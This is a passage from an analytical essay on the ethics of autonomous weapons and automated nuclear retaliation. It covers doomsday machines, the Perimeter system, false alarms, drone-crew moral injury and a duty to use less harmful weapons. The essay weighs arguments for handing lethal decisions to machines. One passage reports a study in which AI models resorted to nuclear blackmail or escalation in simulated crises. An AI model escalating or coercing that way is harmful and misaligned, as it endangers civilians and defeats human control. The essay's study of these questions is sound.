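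He supports the separation with a puzzle. An eccentric offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her sick for a day. The money arrives in the morning, whether or not she later drinks. She has an excellent reason to form the intention but, once she has the money, no reason to carry it out.

The puzzle also shows why such intentions are hard to form. Someone who knows she will have no reason to drink the toxin can hardly intend to drink it. Kavka thinks, similarly, that a rational and moral leader cannot simply resolve to retaliate when doing so would be pointless. She would first have to corrupt herself, perhaps through a re-education programme that made her vengeful, or hand control to a vengeful subordinate or a machine.

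In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, Finkelstein gives a less extreme example, in which a military commander may permissibly threaten disproportionate retaliation even though carrying it out would not ordinarily be permissible. But in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that threatening to use weapons violates humanitarian law if the use itself would. MacIntosh suggests that the threat in his third case could satisfy the laws of war as well as morality, but on the court's view it could not satisfy the laws of war.

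### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, has his own account of why a resolute commander would carry out a threat that failed to deter. He thinks it is always irrational to act against one's own desires, and that the desires themselves should change. His example is a leader who wants as little harm as possible to everyone. The best way to get this may be to start wanting as little harm as possible except for the harm of carrying out a threat she had to make. She can then sincerely intend to retaliate, and if the attack comes, she will want to retaliate. MacIntosh believes a fully rational person's desires would change this way without outside help, much as her beliefs change when she sees new evidence.

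The change of desires is meant to solve a problem he finds in both versions of Gauthier's theory. If the leader's desires stay the same, then once the attack has happened, her best disposition is not to retaliate. She would switch to it, and her enemy could predict this. With the new desire she has no reason to switch, because switching would stop her from getting what she now wants.

The philosopher David Lewis, who sides with Kavka, replies to an argument of this sort in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984). He says that if someone implants in herself a desire that does not fit with her other desires, acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense. MacIntosh could answer that a fully rational person would adjust the conflicting desires too.

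The moral difficulty is more serious. MacIntosh built his cases around a person with morally acceptable goals who wants the highest expected moral utility. Someone who has come to prefer pointless retaliation to sparing the civilians it will kill no longer fits that description. Her new desires may make the retaliation rational for her, but they don't make those civilians liable to be killed. Kavka calls this kind of change corruption, which seems a more accurate moral description than MacIntosh's.

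### Handing the retaliation to a machine

A machine can carry out a threat of retaliation without anyone having to become vengeful. MacIntosh writes in *Fire and Forget* that it can arguably be rational and moral to arrange for things that one could not rationally or morally do oneself. He explains in his 2013 article that when a locked-in device retaliates, nobody is choosing to retaliate at that moment, so only the earlier choice to lock it in has to be rational. Kavka similarly argues that the machine has no intentions, and that the person who sets it up intends to prevent an attack. At most, that person intends to risk starting a physical process that ends in retaliation, so the question is whether the risk is justified.

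Handing retaliation to a machine removes one possible wrong, a person's decision to kill when killing can no longer do any good, but it does not remove the killing. In an earlier article, *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) sets out an argument that if an attack comes, the machine's retaliation is part of the act of setting it up, because its owner wanted a mechanism that would retaliate. He also accepts that nations are responsible for what their doomsday devices do. On this view, any wrong occurs when the device is activated, so whoever activates it must be able to justify the whole gamble at that point, including the deaths if it fails.

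The same article mentions hiring a killer as another way to arrange what one could not do oneself. The comparison reflects badly on doomsday machines, but it isn't decisive, because people who build them, unlike people who hire killers, hope that no one will be killed.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin thinks that some of these gambles are wrong even if they would probably succeed. Kavka discusses Dworkin's comparison of two imaginary defences that deflect incoming missiles. One can only return them to their launch sites, which kills civilians if those sites are near cities. The other sends them to targets chosen in advance, and its owners choose cities to deter attack. The two defences might kill equally many civilians, but only the second uses the danger to them as a means of deterrence. Kavka replies that this difference may reflect the owners' values, but that the second defence can still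 be permissible if the danger is small enough and the benefit large enough. Anyone who agrees with Dworkin will reject a doomsday machine aimed at cities whatever the odds, but might accept one aimed at remote military bases.

MacIntosh's 2013 article also contains a proviso that the device should not retaliate if it turns out that the threat could never have made an attack less likely, for instance because an enemy officer launched a missile by mistake. The proviso is sensible, but it fits badly with the doomsday case. Somebody or something has to apply it after the attack and before the retaliation, and the doomsday machine was supposed to rule out that kind of reconsideration.

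### How reliable the machine has to be

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on accidents. Let an enemy attack do 100 units of harm, and suppose that without any threat there is a 10% chance of one in a given year. The expected harm is 0.10 × 100 = 10. A doomsday machine cuts the chance of attack to 1%, but any attack now triggers retaliation, which adds 300 units of harm. That gives 0.01 × (100 + 300) = 4. The machine may also go off when nobody has attacked, which does 300 units of harm by itself. If the yearly chance of such an accident is p, then:

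expected harm with the machine = 4 + 300p

This is less than 10 only if p is below 2%. If an accidental strike led the enemy to strike back, the harm from an accident would rise to 400 and the limit would fall to 1.5%. If retaliation added 900 instead of 300, the machine would be no better than having no threat, even if it never malfunctioned. So MacIntosh's condition that accidents be extremely unlikely is necessary but may not be sufficient, because the threat also has to deter well enough to make up for the harm retaliation does when deterrence fails.

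Having no threat is also a weak baseline for judging the machine. Suppose a human leader controls the missiles and would retaliate half the time, which is enough to reduce the chance of attack to 2%. The expected harm is then 0.02 × (100 + 150) = 5, only one unit more than with a perfect machine. The machine loses this advantage if its yearly chance of an accident is more than a third of a percentage point higher than the leader's.

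Automation seems to make threats somewhat more convincing. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz asked more than 100 sitting British MPs and over 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had attacked Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. In one version, humans controlled the decision to strike, and in the other, an automated system would react when it detected NATO's intervention. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* reports that the automated threat made the public over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and MPs about 9% more likely to support withdrawing from Estonia's defence.

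Most participants did not change their position, so automation made the threat only moderately more credible. In this scenario, the added credibility also helped the aggressor. MacIntosh assumes that the person making the threat has good aims, but an automatic threat would be just as useful to someone trying to keep a conquest.

Lewis doubts that nuclear deterrence needs the extra credibility. He thinks a large arsenal is frightening enough even if its owners intend to strike back only when that would be right, for example to destroy missiles the enemy has not yet fired. He also points out that after a nuclear attack, a leader would not know how much of the country was left or whether a counterattack might save it. Kavka is less confident, because a threat must also deter reckless future leaders, and states may be slow to recognize such a leader, as the Western democracies were with Hitler.

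Kavka's worry is a reason to want a stronger threat, but Lewis's point about uncertainty counts against automating it. If a counterattack might be either useless or the only way to save the country, somebody has to judge which it is. A machine that always retaliates would do so even when restraint was the better choice.

### Perimeter and the false alarms

The Soviet Union came closest to building a doomsday machine. Its Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz write that if the system could not reach the top leadership, it could automatically transfer launch authority to a lower-ranking operator. This was meant to guarantee a counterstrike even if the leaders were dead.

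Perimeter therefore automated the transfer of authority but left the launch to a person. That makes it a poor example of MacIntosh's doomsday machine, which activates "no matter what". The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an enemy who did not know about it. It could still have reassured Soviet leaders that someone would retaliate, giving them less reason to rush a launch on a warning that might be false.

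False warnings have occurred. On November 9, 1979, computers at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellite and radar data, which showed no launches. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would be much larger and told his superiors the system was malfunctioning. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

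A machine that retaliated on a satellite warning alone would have launched in 1983. A machine could have avoided the 1979 mistake by comparing the computer display with the radar data, as the officers did. Perimeter would probably not have reacted to either alarm, because no bombs had exploded and the leaders were still in contact. A machine that waits for explosions is protected against this kind of false alarm, but it has to survive the first strike and distinguish a nuclear attack from a single accident or a terrorist's bomb.

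No state has launched a nuclear weapon at another by accident since 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power, but this record can't show that the risk was below the limit in the example. If the chance of an accidental launch had been 2% every year, there would have been about a one in five chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without one. The record also comes from arsenals that people controlled, and in 1983 a person's judgment was one of the safeguards.

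MacIntosh's suggestion of using a sophisticated artificial intelligence would need separate evidence, and the evidence so far is discouraging. According to Pravda.ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, researchers at King's College London found that advanced AI models resorted to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95% of simulated crises. Managing a simulated crisis is a different task from recognizing one specific kind of attack, so we can infer little from the result about a simple automatic trigger. It is more relevant to MacIntosh's proposal, because he wants artificial intelligence to handle situations that are too complex and fast for people.

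### Promises to keep humans in control

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, cited in Fakti.bg's *Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that the United States needs its own Dead Hand to deter an attack on Washington. But the introduction to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former American officials, says that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not.

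In November 2024, however, the United States and China jointly declared that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), by the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp in War on the Rocks, calls this a valuable first step that leaves much work to do. Russia did not join the agreement, according to the Bulgarian outlet Pogled.info.

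In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for exclusively human control over nuclear command systems. Pravda.ru reports that no nuclear-armed state supported it, and that these states objected to vague language that could restrict military development. It also reports that no nuclear power has given artificial intelligence the authority to launch.

American, Chinese and Russian officials discussed a three-way agreement around the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen. Before the summit, Pogled.info wrote that nobody had officially confirmed a final text. Even a written promise would be hard to verify, because governments can count missile silos by satellite but can't inspect software that way.

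It is also unclear what would count as keeping the promise. Perimeter left the launch to a human, so a state could build something similar and truthfully say that a human decides. But an operator who has lost contact with the leadership and relies on the machine to know what has happened is in much the same position as the supervisor in Heyns's example, who has no grounds for overruling the machine.

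## Using machines to spare the people who would have to kill

In three of his cases, MacIntosh assumes that a killing is justified. He argues that an autonomous weapon should do it, either because killing would damage the person who would otherwise have to do it or because a person could do it only in a morally worse way.

### Trauma and coarsening

MacIntosh first supposes that some people must die to save many others, and that nobody disputes this. A human who did the killing might develop crippling post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and become suicidal, or she might become coarsened and more likely to do evil later. MacIntosh counts both as moral harms, because either would make it harder for her to fulfil her duties to others and herself.

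In his Blog of the APA post on the moral case for autonomous weapons, Erich Riesen argues that the same concern can create a duty to use them. The philosopher Bradley Strawser defended remotely piloted drones on the principle that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. Riesen extends this principle to moral and psychological risk, and concludes that states are obligated to deploy autonomous weapons if those weapons follow the laws of war as well as human-controlled weapons do on average. Without that condition, an army could protect its own soldiers' consciences at the expense of civilians.

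MacIntosh also points out that some people in the loop already follow rules so rigid that they have no real decision to make. They feel guilty about the deaths anyway, so he would take them out of the loop. But an army could instead give them a real decision. Jai Galliott, quoted in *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander 2025), suggests that operators may suffer moral injury when an autonomous system limits their ability to ensure that a killing is just.

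### Delegating the act and delegating the decision

MacIntosh distinguishes two degrees of delegation. A person can decide that someone has to die and let a machine carry out the decision, or she can let the machine decide whether anyone has to die. For the second degree, he imagines a program so sophisticated that the machine is in effect a morally autonomous agent, which would make the right choices without suffering for them.

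Letting a machine carry out the decision spares the operator the act of killing, but she still knows that she made the decision. Most of the weapons people argue about fall between the two degrees of delegation. The operator decides that a weapon may attack armoured vehicles in a valley, and the weapon selects the vehicles. She hasn't chosen which people to kill, but she has decided that people will probably die, and no other moral agent has taken over that decision.

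MacIntosh thinks armies already accept this kind of delegation. A commander gives a subordinate a task, the subordinate applies his own detailed criteria for when to kill, and the commander can't say in advance who will die, how or when. This eases the commander's conscience, which some people might think wrong. MacIntosh defends it on the grounds that there is no better way to fight a war, and that commanders, who must make deadly decisions repeatedly, can escape moral fatigue only by leaving the details to others. He thinks delegating to a machine has the further advantage of relieving the commander without burdening a subordinate's conscience.

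Alexander, a US Navy officer, uses the same comparison to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. A Marine commander cannot control what each Marine does once deployed, but still feels responsible for it, and Alexander expects the operator of an autonomous weapon to feel the same. Both views can be right if delegation lightens the commander's burden without removing it. A lighter burden would be enough for MacIntosh's argument if the relief is significant.

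### The firing squad

The members of a firing squad don't know which of them fired the fatal shot, and this spares each one's conscience. MacIntosh imagines several operators who each launch a drone at the same target. If they can track and recall their drones, they can work out whose is most likely to kill. That operator recalls the drone, which makes another drone the most likely to kill, so its operator recalls it too.

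MacIntosh calls this a "regress of yank-backs" and describes three ways it could end. Every operator may pull back, so that nobody does the job. The last one may realize too late that his drone will be the fatal one, or an operator may go ahead knowing that his will be. In either case, he faces the guilt alone. MacIntosh concludes that it might be better if the operators never found out.

The problem arises because each operator can see which drone is likely to kill but can recall only his own. The group could have a supervisor who can recall all the drones together but doesn't know which one will strike first. If a child walked up to the target, the supervisor could stop the attack without exposing anyone in the squad. So the case supports hiding some information from the operators, but only weakly supports making the drones impossible to recall.

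Riesen argues more generally for spreading the burden. He compares a lone commander who orders a strike that kills three civilians with a panel of eleven people who reach the same decision by blind vote. If the decision turns out to be wrong, he thinks it is better for many people to share the blame. He compares blame to pain, which is worse when one person feels 100 units than when 100 people feel one unit each.

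The comparison works for guilt only if guilt is divided among the people who share it. Suppose, for illustration, that the badness of guilt grows with its square. One person who feels 100 units then suffers 100² = 10,000, while ten people who feel 10 units each suffer a total of 10 × 10² = 1,000. But if each of the ten feels 50 units, the total is 10 × 50² = 25,000, which is worse than if one person had borne the guilt alone. With ten people, sharing helps only if each feels less than about a third of the guilt that one person would have felt alone.

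### The grenade and the shrapnel

MacIntosh's third case is about killings that are less bad because they are random. A few people in a room must be stopped to save many others. Someone could throw in a grenade, which would kill some, maim some and slightly injure others. Or someone could move around the room at super speed with a sack of shrapnel, deciding which piece to push into which body. The injuries would be the same, but MacIntosh thinks the second method is morally worse.

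He assumes that everyone in the room is equally liable to be killed, so any choice among them would have to be arbitrary. Using the grenade requires only one questionable decision, and chance then determines who is killed. He writes that robots can "randomize and so democratize violence", and suggests that an autonomous weapon could have a similar effect over a large open area by attacking targets of opportunity with grenade-like weapons.

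MacIntosh accepts that knowing more about the people would reverse the judgment. If one man is a father, another is a psychopath and a third is unlikely to harm anyone again, the attacker should choose carefully, killing the psychopath and injuring the others only enough to put them out of the war.

This limits the case more than it may seem to. An autonomous weapon that picks its targets by sensor may hit whoever is slowest or shows up best in infrared. Such criteria are arbitrary but not random, and they give people very unequal chances of being hit. Engineers would have to build in a real lottery, and they would have a reason to do so only while the weapon has little information about its targets. Once it can tell people apart as well as MacIntosh's precision cases require, it should usually use that information, which makes it more like the person with the sack of shrapnel than like a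 grenade.

### What studies of drone crews have found

The closest evidence on whether distance from a killing protects the killer psychologically comes from drone crews. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) uses the records of 678,548 enlisted US soldiers from 2012 to 2014, of whom 2,856 had served as drone operators. Clinicians diagnosed PTSD in 3.26% of the operators and 6.87% of the others. The operators' rate of new diagnoses was 34% lower after adjustment for age, combat deployments and other differences.

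This is a large study, but it compares drone operators with all other enlisted soldiers, from infantry to clerks, so it can't separate the effect of killing remotely from other differences between jobs. Many of the operators may never have killed anyone, since army drones are used mainly for reconnaissance. The researchers followed soldiers for only about two and a half years on average, and note that operators may play down symptoms to keep their jobs.

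The US Air Force uses its drones for more strikes. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) covers 715 of its drone personnel who had witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time. According to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019), 6.15% of them met the symptom criteria for PTSD. The risk was higher for those who had seen more events in which bystanders died, and for those who felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death. This suggests that people can still suffer when they share responsibility for a death, which weakens the case for spreading responsibility as a firing squad does.

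MacIntosh is worried about moral injury as well as PTSD. Moral injury is lasting harm from doing, failing to prevent, witnessing or suffering something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs. It mainly involves guilt, shame, anger and loss of trust, rather than the fear that is central to PTSD. Psychiatry's standard diagnostic manual does not list moral injury, so researchers measure it with questionnaires.

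The most recent evidence on drone crews comes from a US Air Force survey of about 370 active-duty personnel. Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, compared 16 kinds of remote combat event with the crews' answers about moral injury. Events that involved non-combatants or a sense of responsibility were most strongly linked to moral injury, especially to the distress of witnessing wrongs. The survey shows only an association, and the researchers suggest that some of the worst affected may already have left the service.

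Studies of veterans in general also find that much moral injury has little to do with the veterans' own decisions. For *The prevalence of moral distress and moral injury among U.S. veterans*, Litz, Walker and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,002 veterans in 2023 and classified 5.9% as having moral injury. Among those who had been through a potentially morally injurious event, in the military or elsewhere, about 45% reported witnessing a wrong and 14% committing one.

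In the Swedish study *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, 504 veterans reported a morally challenging situation on deployment, but only eight of them scored above the cutoff for moral injury. Several described being unable to act. One could not get a badly wounded civilian woman flown to the camp hospital because others refused, and another had to leave a police post without help.

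### Whether the burden disappears or moves

None of these studies tests MacIntosh's proposal. Alexander writes that the only data on moral distress from new military technology come from drone crews, where a human still takes part in every step of an attack. The US defence legislation for fiscal 2026 orders a Pentagon study of the mental health effects of piloting drones in combat, according to Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026). The study is to measure moral injury as well as PTSD, according to DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025), but it too will be about people who operate drones.

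The existing evidence gives some reason to doubt that relieving operators of the final decision would help them much. If witnessing is a large part of the harm, an operator who activates a weapon and then watches it kill a family is spared little. An army could switch off the video, but then nobody would see a mistake in time to stop it. Studying the film afterwards, as MacIntosh recommends, would bring back some of the distress.

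Alexander expects some of the burden to pass to the person who deploys the weapon. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a child runs in front of a truck and the driver hits her. The driver isn't to blame, but he will feel terrible, and we would think something was wrong with him if he didn't. Alexander thinks the owner of a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian would feel much the same. He also cites reports that bomb disposal soldiers named their robots, mourned them and occasionally risked their lives to protect them, so an operator may not see an autonomous weapon as having acted on its own. Alexander presents this argument as a theoretical exploration.

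If one operator with an autonomous weapon replaces ten drone crews, fewer people will suffer, but the remaining operator may feel responsible for many more deaths. If guilt is worse when it is concentrated, as Riesen holds, this could cancel out some of the benefit. He expects designers, manufacturers and senior officers to take on much of the guilt. They will bear the blame for some errors, but an engineer who never sees the attack may not feel guilty about it.

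A more accurate weapon would probably reduce the psychological harm to operators whether a person or a machine makes the final decision, because bystander deaths are so strongly linked to distress. Armies could get the same benefit by giving human operators better sensors.

### Conscience as a restraint

Some people think it would be a loss if machines spared the consciences of those who would otherwise have to kill. Paul Scharre, whom Alexander quotes, grants that there would be less suffering if machines did the killing, but writes that "Someone should bear the moral burden of war". Woolley (2025), in *Remotely Piloted Air Systems and Moral Injury*, argues from inside the Royal Air Force that moral injury is inevitable in war and could even be desirable in a service that recruits from a society where killing is unacceptable. She suggests that a service in which nobody suffered from it could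 have a serious cultural problem.

Woolley argues that distress can be evidence of a working conscience. This doesn't mean the distress is good, or that an army should leave people exposed to it. Woolley wants the air force to do more to protect its drone crews.

The case for restraint is stronger when it concerns future killings. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, warns of "moral deskilling". Soldiers acquire many military virtues through practice on the job, so if machines take over that practice, the virtues will gradually disappear. *Crimes of Dispassion* points to colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide, in which people often killed dispassionately through systems that spread responsibility among many people. MacIntosh recommends both features, since he wants a machine without pangs of conscience and a squad in which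 nobody knows who killed.

MacIntosh could answer that in his cases everyone agrees the killing is necessary. If a scruple stops such a killing, the people it would have saved die, and anyone who feels guilty afterwards suffers for having done the right thing. He could also say that killing wears down the conscience, so sparing people from it protects the restraint that his critics value. Güneysu fears that soldiers will lose their virtues through too little practice, while MacIntosh fears that they will lose them by killing. Both could be right, because soldiers can practise restraint by holding fire, and killing may add nothing to that practice.

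The studies of drone crews cannot settle whether killing harms the people who do it, because they measure distress. A soldier who has become callous might report very little distress, so a low rate of PTSD or moral injury could mean either that the crews are unharmed or that they have stopped caring about killing.

MacIntosh's answer also depends on who judges the killing necessary. His example assumes that it is, but in a war somebody has to decide, and dread of killing is one reason people check whether it is really necessary. Officials who know that nobody will be distressed by carrying out a strike may find it easier to call the next one necessary. Riesen responds to a similar worry about going to war too readily by saying that it applies to any technology that makes fighting safer, and that whether it is true is an empirical question.

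The objection is much weaker if a human still decides that someone must die and the machine only carries out the decision. The person who judges the killing necessary then has to live with that judgment, but nobody has to do the killing. MacIntosh would lose little by accepting this limit in his trauma case, since he stipulates that people already know the killing is required. Letting the machine also decide whether anyone must die is harder to defend, because then nobody who might be troubled by that decision has to make it.

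## The duty to use whichever weapon harms fewest innocents

The most common argument for a duty to use autonomous weapons is that they could spare civilians near the target, not that they could spare soldiers from having to kill. In paragraph 65 of his 2013 report, Heyns records the suggestion that if engineers could program the weapons to follow the laws of war better than the human alternatives, "there could in fact be an obligation to use them". He compares this to the argument by some human rights groups that armies with "smart" bombs should use them instead of less discriminating ones.

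This argument depends only on the principle that anyone who is going to attack must choose the way that endangers the fewest innocent people. It doesn't require MacIntosh's stronger assumption that people must always do whatever has the highest expected moral utility.

Heyns denies that saving lives settles the matter, so he does not adopt the argument. He cites the lawyer Jonathan Herbach, whose article *Into the Caves of Steel* (2012) applies the legal duty to take precautions to robotic weapons. But Herbach himself concluded that armies should not field autonomous combat robots, because nobody could gauge how well the robots would avoid harming civilians. The American lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher quote this conclusion in *Out of the Loop* (2013) and reject it. Herbach's conclusion is compatible with a duty to use the less harmful weapon, since armies could be forbidden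 to use a weapon until it is known to be less harmful and required to use it after that.

### The law on choosing a weapon

The legal duty comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid, or at least minimize, incidental harm to civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher treat the rule as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. So a commander does not have to choose a less harmful weapon if it would probably fail, it would put its operators in serious danger, or she needs it for a more important target.

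Schmitt and Thurnher argue that the law forbids using an autonomous weapon that would probably harm more civilians than a human-controlled one, if the human-controlled weapon is just as likely to succeed and using it poses no significant risk to its operator. By the same reasoning, a commander must use the autonomous weapon if it would do less harm without any military disadvantage. They add that a ban on autonomous weapons could then hurt civilians, because the commander could still lawfully carry out the more harmful attack as long as the harm was proportionate.

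The duty to choose the less harmful weapon can conflict with the duty to verify targets, because an autonomous weapon might kill fewer civilians on average even though nobody can check its particular targets before launch. Schmitt and Thurnher would have the commander first send a drone, if she can spare one, to narrow down where the enemy forces are and so at least make mistakes less likely.

Few people dispute that attackers should prefer the less harmful weapon. In a position paper quoted by AFCEA, an American military communications association, the ICRC accepts that more precise weapons may help protect civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Off Target* (2003) credited the American-led coalition that invaded Iraq with significant steps to protect civilians, including greater use of precision-guided munitions in populated areas.

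Even so, many of the civilian casualties from the air war came from attacks on senior Iraqi leaders. Docherty of Human Rights Watch told RFE/RL that the bombs could land within a few feet or metres of where they were aimed, but the attackers did not know exactly where the leaders were. Somebody chooses where a smart bomb goes, whereas an autonomous weapon makes part of that choice itself, so its precision is an even weaker guide to how many civilians it will kill. The comparison with smart bombs supports a duty to use the less harmful weapon, but it doesn't show that the autonomous weapon is less harmful.

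### Robots that behave better than soldiers

Arkin, whose robotics research the US Army has partly funded, thinks autonomous weapons could eventually be less harmful. He writes in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that if robots came to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, fewer civilians would die and there might be a moral imperative to use them. He says Human Rights Watch recognized a similar imperative when it called for precision-guided munitions in cities. He therefore finds it contradictory that the organization wants to ban autonomous weapons before research has shown whether they would protect civilians better. Human Rights Watch could reply that armies had already used precision-guided munitions for years when it called for them.

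Arkin gives several reasons for his optimism in an earlier article, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire in uncertain cases. It can have better sensors than human senses, such as radar that works through walls, and can combine information from many sources faster. It can be designed without fear or anger, and without the human tendency to force new information to fit expectations. That tendency may have contributed to an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working alongside soldiers could also report crimes, which might improve the soldiers' behaviour.

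Arkin asks that robots do better than soldiers, not that they be perfect. He expects them to reach this standard in narrow situations, helping human troops, and sooner in wars between states than in fights against insurgents. He also supported Heyns's call for a moratorium and said he was not averse to an outright ban.

Several of his reasons apply equally to robots that a person controls. A remote operator is not in danger either, and can use the same sensors. Software can also restrain a human operator. Arkin has designed a program that blocks a weapon from firing unless the attack satisfies the laws of war and the rules for that mission. In 2015, American forces attacked the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* argues that a drone with this program would not have fired on the hospital, because the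 drone's instructions would have included the coordinates of protected buildings.

But a weapon that fired only when the operator and the program both agreed would have spared the hospital too, and it would give the operator a chance to stop some of the machine's mistakes. So even if a robot on its own behaves better than the average soldier, it doesn't follow that anyone has a duty to use it that way. It would also have to do better than a soldier and a machine working together.

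### Protecting one's own soldiers

Strawser's principle, which Riesen extends to psychological harm, was originally about physical danger. As Olsthoorn (2022) quotes it in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that does not violate the demands of justice, make the world worse, or expose that person to potentially lethal risk. The principle allows such risk if it helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. Strawser concludes that armies have a duty to use drones instead of crewed aircraft when they can do so without a significant loss of capability.

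This duty applies only to justified military action, as Strawser says in a passage quoted in First Things' *Drone Use Is (or at least can be) Moral*. He does not extend it to autonomous weapons, because he thinks the principled objections to them override it. Riesen raises a simpler difficulty in his Blog of the APA post: a drone pilot in Nevada is already about as safe from the enemy as anyone can be. Autonomy would protect soldiers' lives mainly where a remote link would not work and the army would otherwise have to send a crew.

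Protecting soldiers can also endanger civilians. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers must try to reduce civilian deaths even if this increases the risk to themselves. Olsthoorn gives the example of the 1999 Kosovo war, in which about 500 civilians died and NATO had no deaths. The military ethicist Martin Cook said that NATO's bombing would have been more precise if its aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews.

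Strawser's principle excludes means that violate the demands of justice, so it does not automatically favour flying high. But it doesn't settle how much danger civilians should bear for a pilot's safety. If an autonomous weapon is safer for both soldiers and civilians, Strawser's and Walzer's principles both favour it. If it saves three soldiers and kills three more civilians, the two principles may conflict, and the crucial question is then one of what Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, call fairness in the redistribution of risk.

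In *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Riesen (2022) also argues for a duty to develop autonomous weapons because they would allow armies to fight less lethally. He considers both this duty and the duty to spare soldiers psychological harm prima facie, meaning that stronger reasons can override them. Soldiers can rarely rely on non-lethal weapons because they may die if the weapons fail. A robot can take that risk because nobody suffers if the enemy destroys it. Riesen mentions John Canning's idea of a machine that targets weapons rather than the people carrying them, which would disarm a frightened civilian with a gun without killing him.

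Riesen acknowledges that the argument from non-lethal weapons applies equally to remote-controlled robots. It is also a strange argument for using a lethal weapon, because if a robot can disarm people safely, the duty to do the least harm requires the army to disarm them rather than kill them. This fits Riesen's main conclusion that governments should continue to develop autonomous weapons and not ban them now.

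### Do democracies have to field them?

The Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* makes the broader claim that it is "morally imperative" for democracies to develop, field and, if necessary, use autonomous weapons. Its author, T. X. Hammes, is a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and at the National Defense University, which is part of the US Department of Defense. He writes that the views are his own, not the department's.

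Hammes bases his argument on the war in Ukraine. Ukraine ordered 200,000 drones for 2023 and had trained 10,000 drone pilots when he wrote. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and pilots. Autonomous drones do not need these links, and an army can fly thousands of them at once without finding a pilot for each. Hammes thinks it is deeply unethical for a country to choose war and then send its citizens to fight without the weapons to win. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, the retired US Air Force general David Deptula similarly warns that restrictions would probably put more lives at risk.

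Hammes concedes that refusing autonomous weapons was right for the American drone strikes on individuals that staff spent days or weeks preparing, and would still be right in such conditions. So his argument applies to large, fast wars against an enemy who can jam communications. He expects that refusing autonomous weapons in those wars would lead to many military and civilian deaths, and possibly defeat, but he doesn't estimate how many civilians the drones themselves would kill.

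His argument is also mainly about winning, so it creates a duty only for a country that is right to fight, and democracies are not always right to fight. A dictator who has invaded a neighbour could also say it would be wrong to send his soldiers into battle without the best weapons.

### When there would be a duty

The first condition for a duty to use the weapon that kills the fewest civilians is that the attack is justified. An invader has no such duty because he is obliged to call off the attack, though he should still choose that weapon if he is going to attack anyway.

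The duty also applies only when the army has the weapon available. If a commander has only one autonomous weapon, and it would save one civilian in this attack but five in a later one, the commander should keep it for the later attack. A country that has no such weapons can't have a duty to use them, although Riesen would say it has some duty to develop them.

The weapon must have passed tests for the setting where the army will use it. In autonomous mode, the British Brimstone missile only has to tell kinds of vehicle apart, such as tanks and passenger cars, within the area its operators have set. An autonomous checkpoint guard would have to make much finer distinctions between people. The Dakota Digital Academy article uses this contrast to argue that states should test each weapon in realistic conditions for its particular uses. Article 36 of the same 1977 treaty already requires states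 to review whether new weapons are lawful.

The German research institute GIGA writes that the autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants in complex urban areas. Outsiders disagree about how autonomous those weapons are, but if GIGA is right, nobody could have a duty to send them into a crowded city when a more reliable weapon is available. GIGA also considers reviews meaningless for weapons that continue to learn once deployed. An army can avoid this problem by freezing the software before testing it, but would have to test it again after every update.

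Finally, the duty applies only if no other option would do better. The alternatives include a supervised weapon, capturing the enemy and not attacking at all, which is easy to overlook when comparing weapons. Olsthoorn notes that drones may kill fewer civilians than crewed aircraft would in the same circumstances, but more than not using force would. The United States has used drones for killings in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen, where it could not have used crewed aircraft. Heyns thought that if the public would not support a ground invasion, the true alternative to unmanned weapons might be no force at all. He also warned that autonomous weapons could reduce the deaths in each conflict but still increase the total by making conflicts more frequent.

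### A strike on a gun battery

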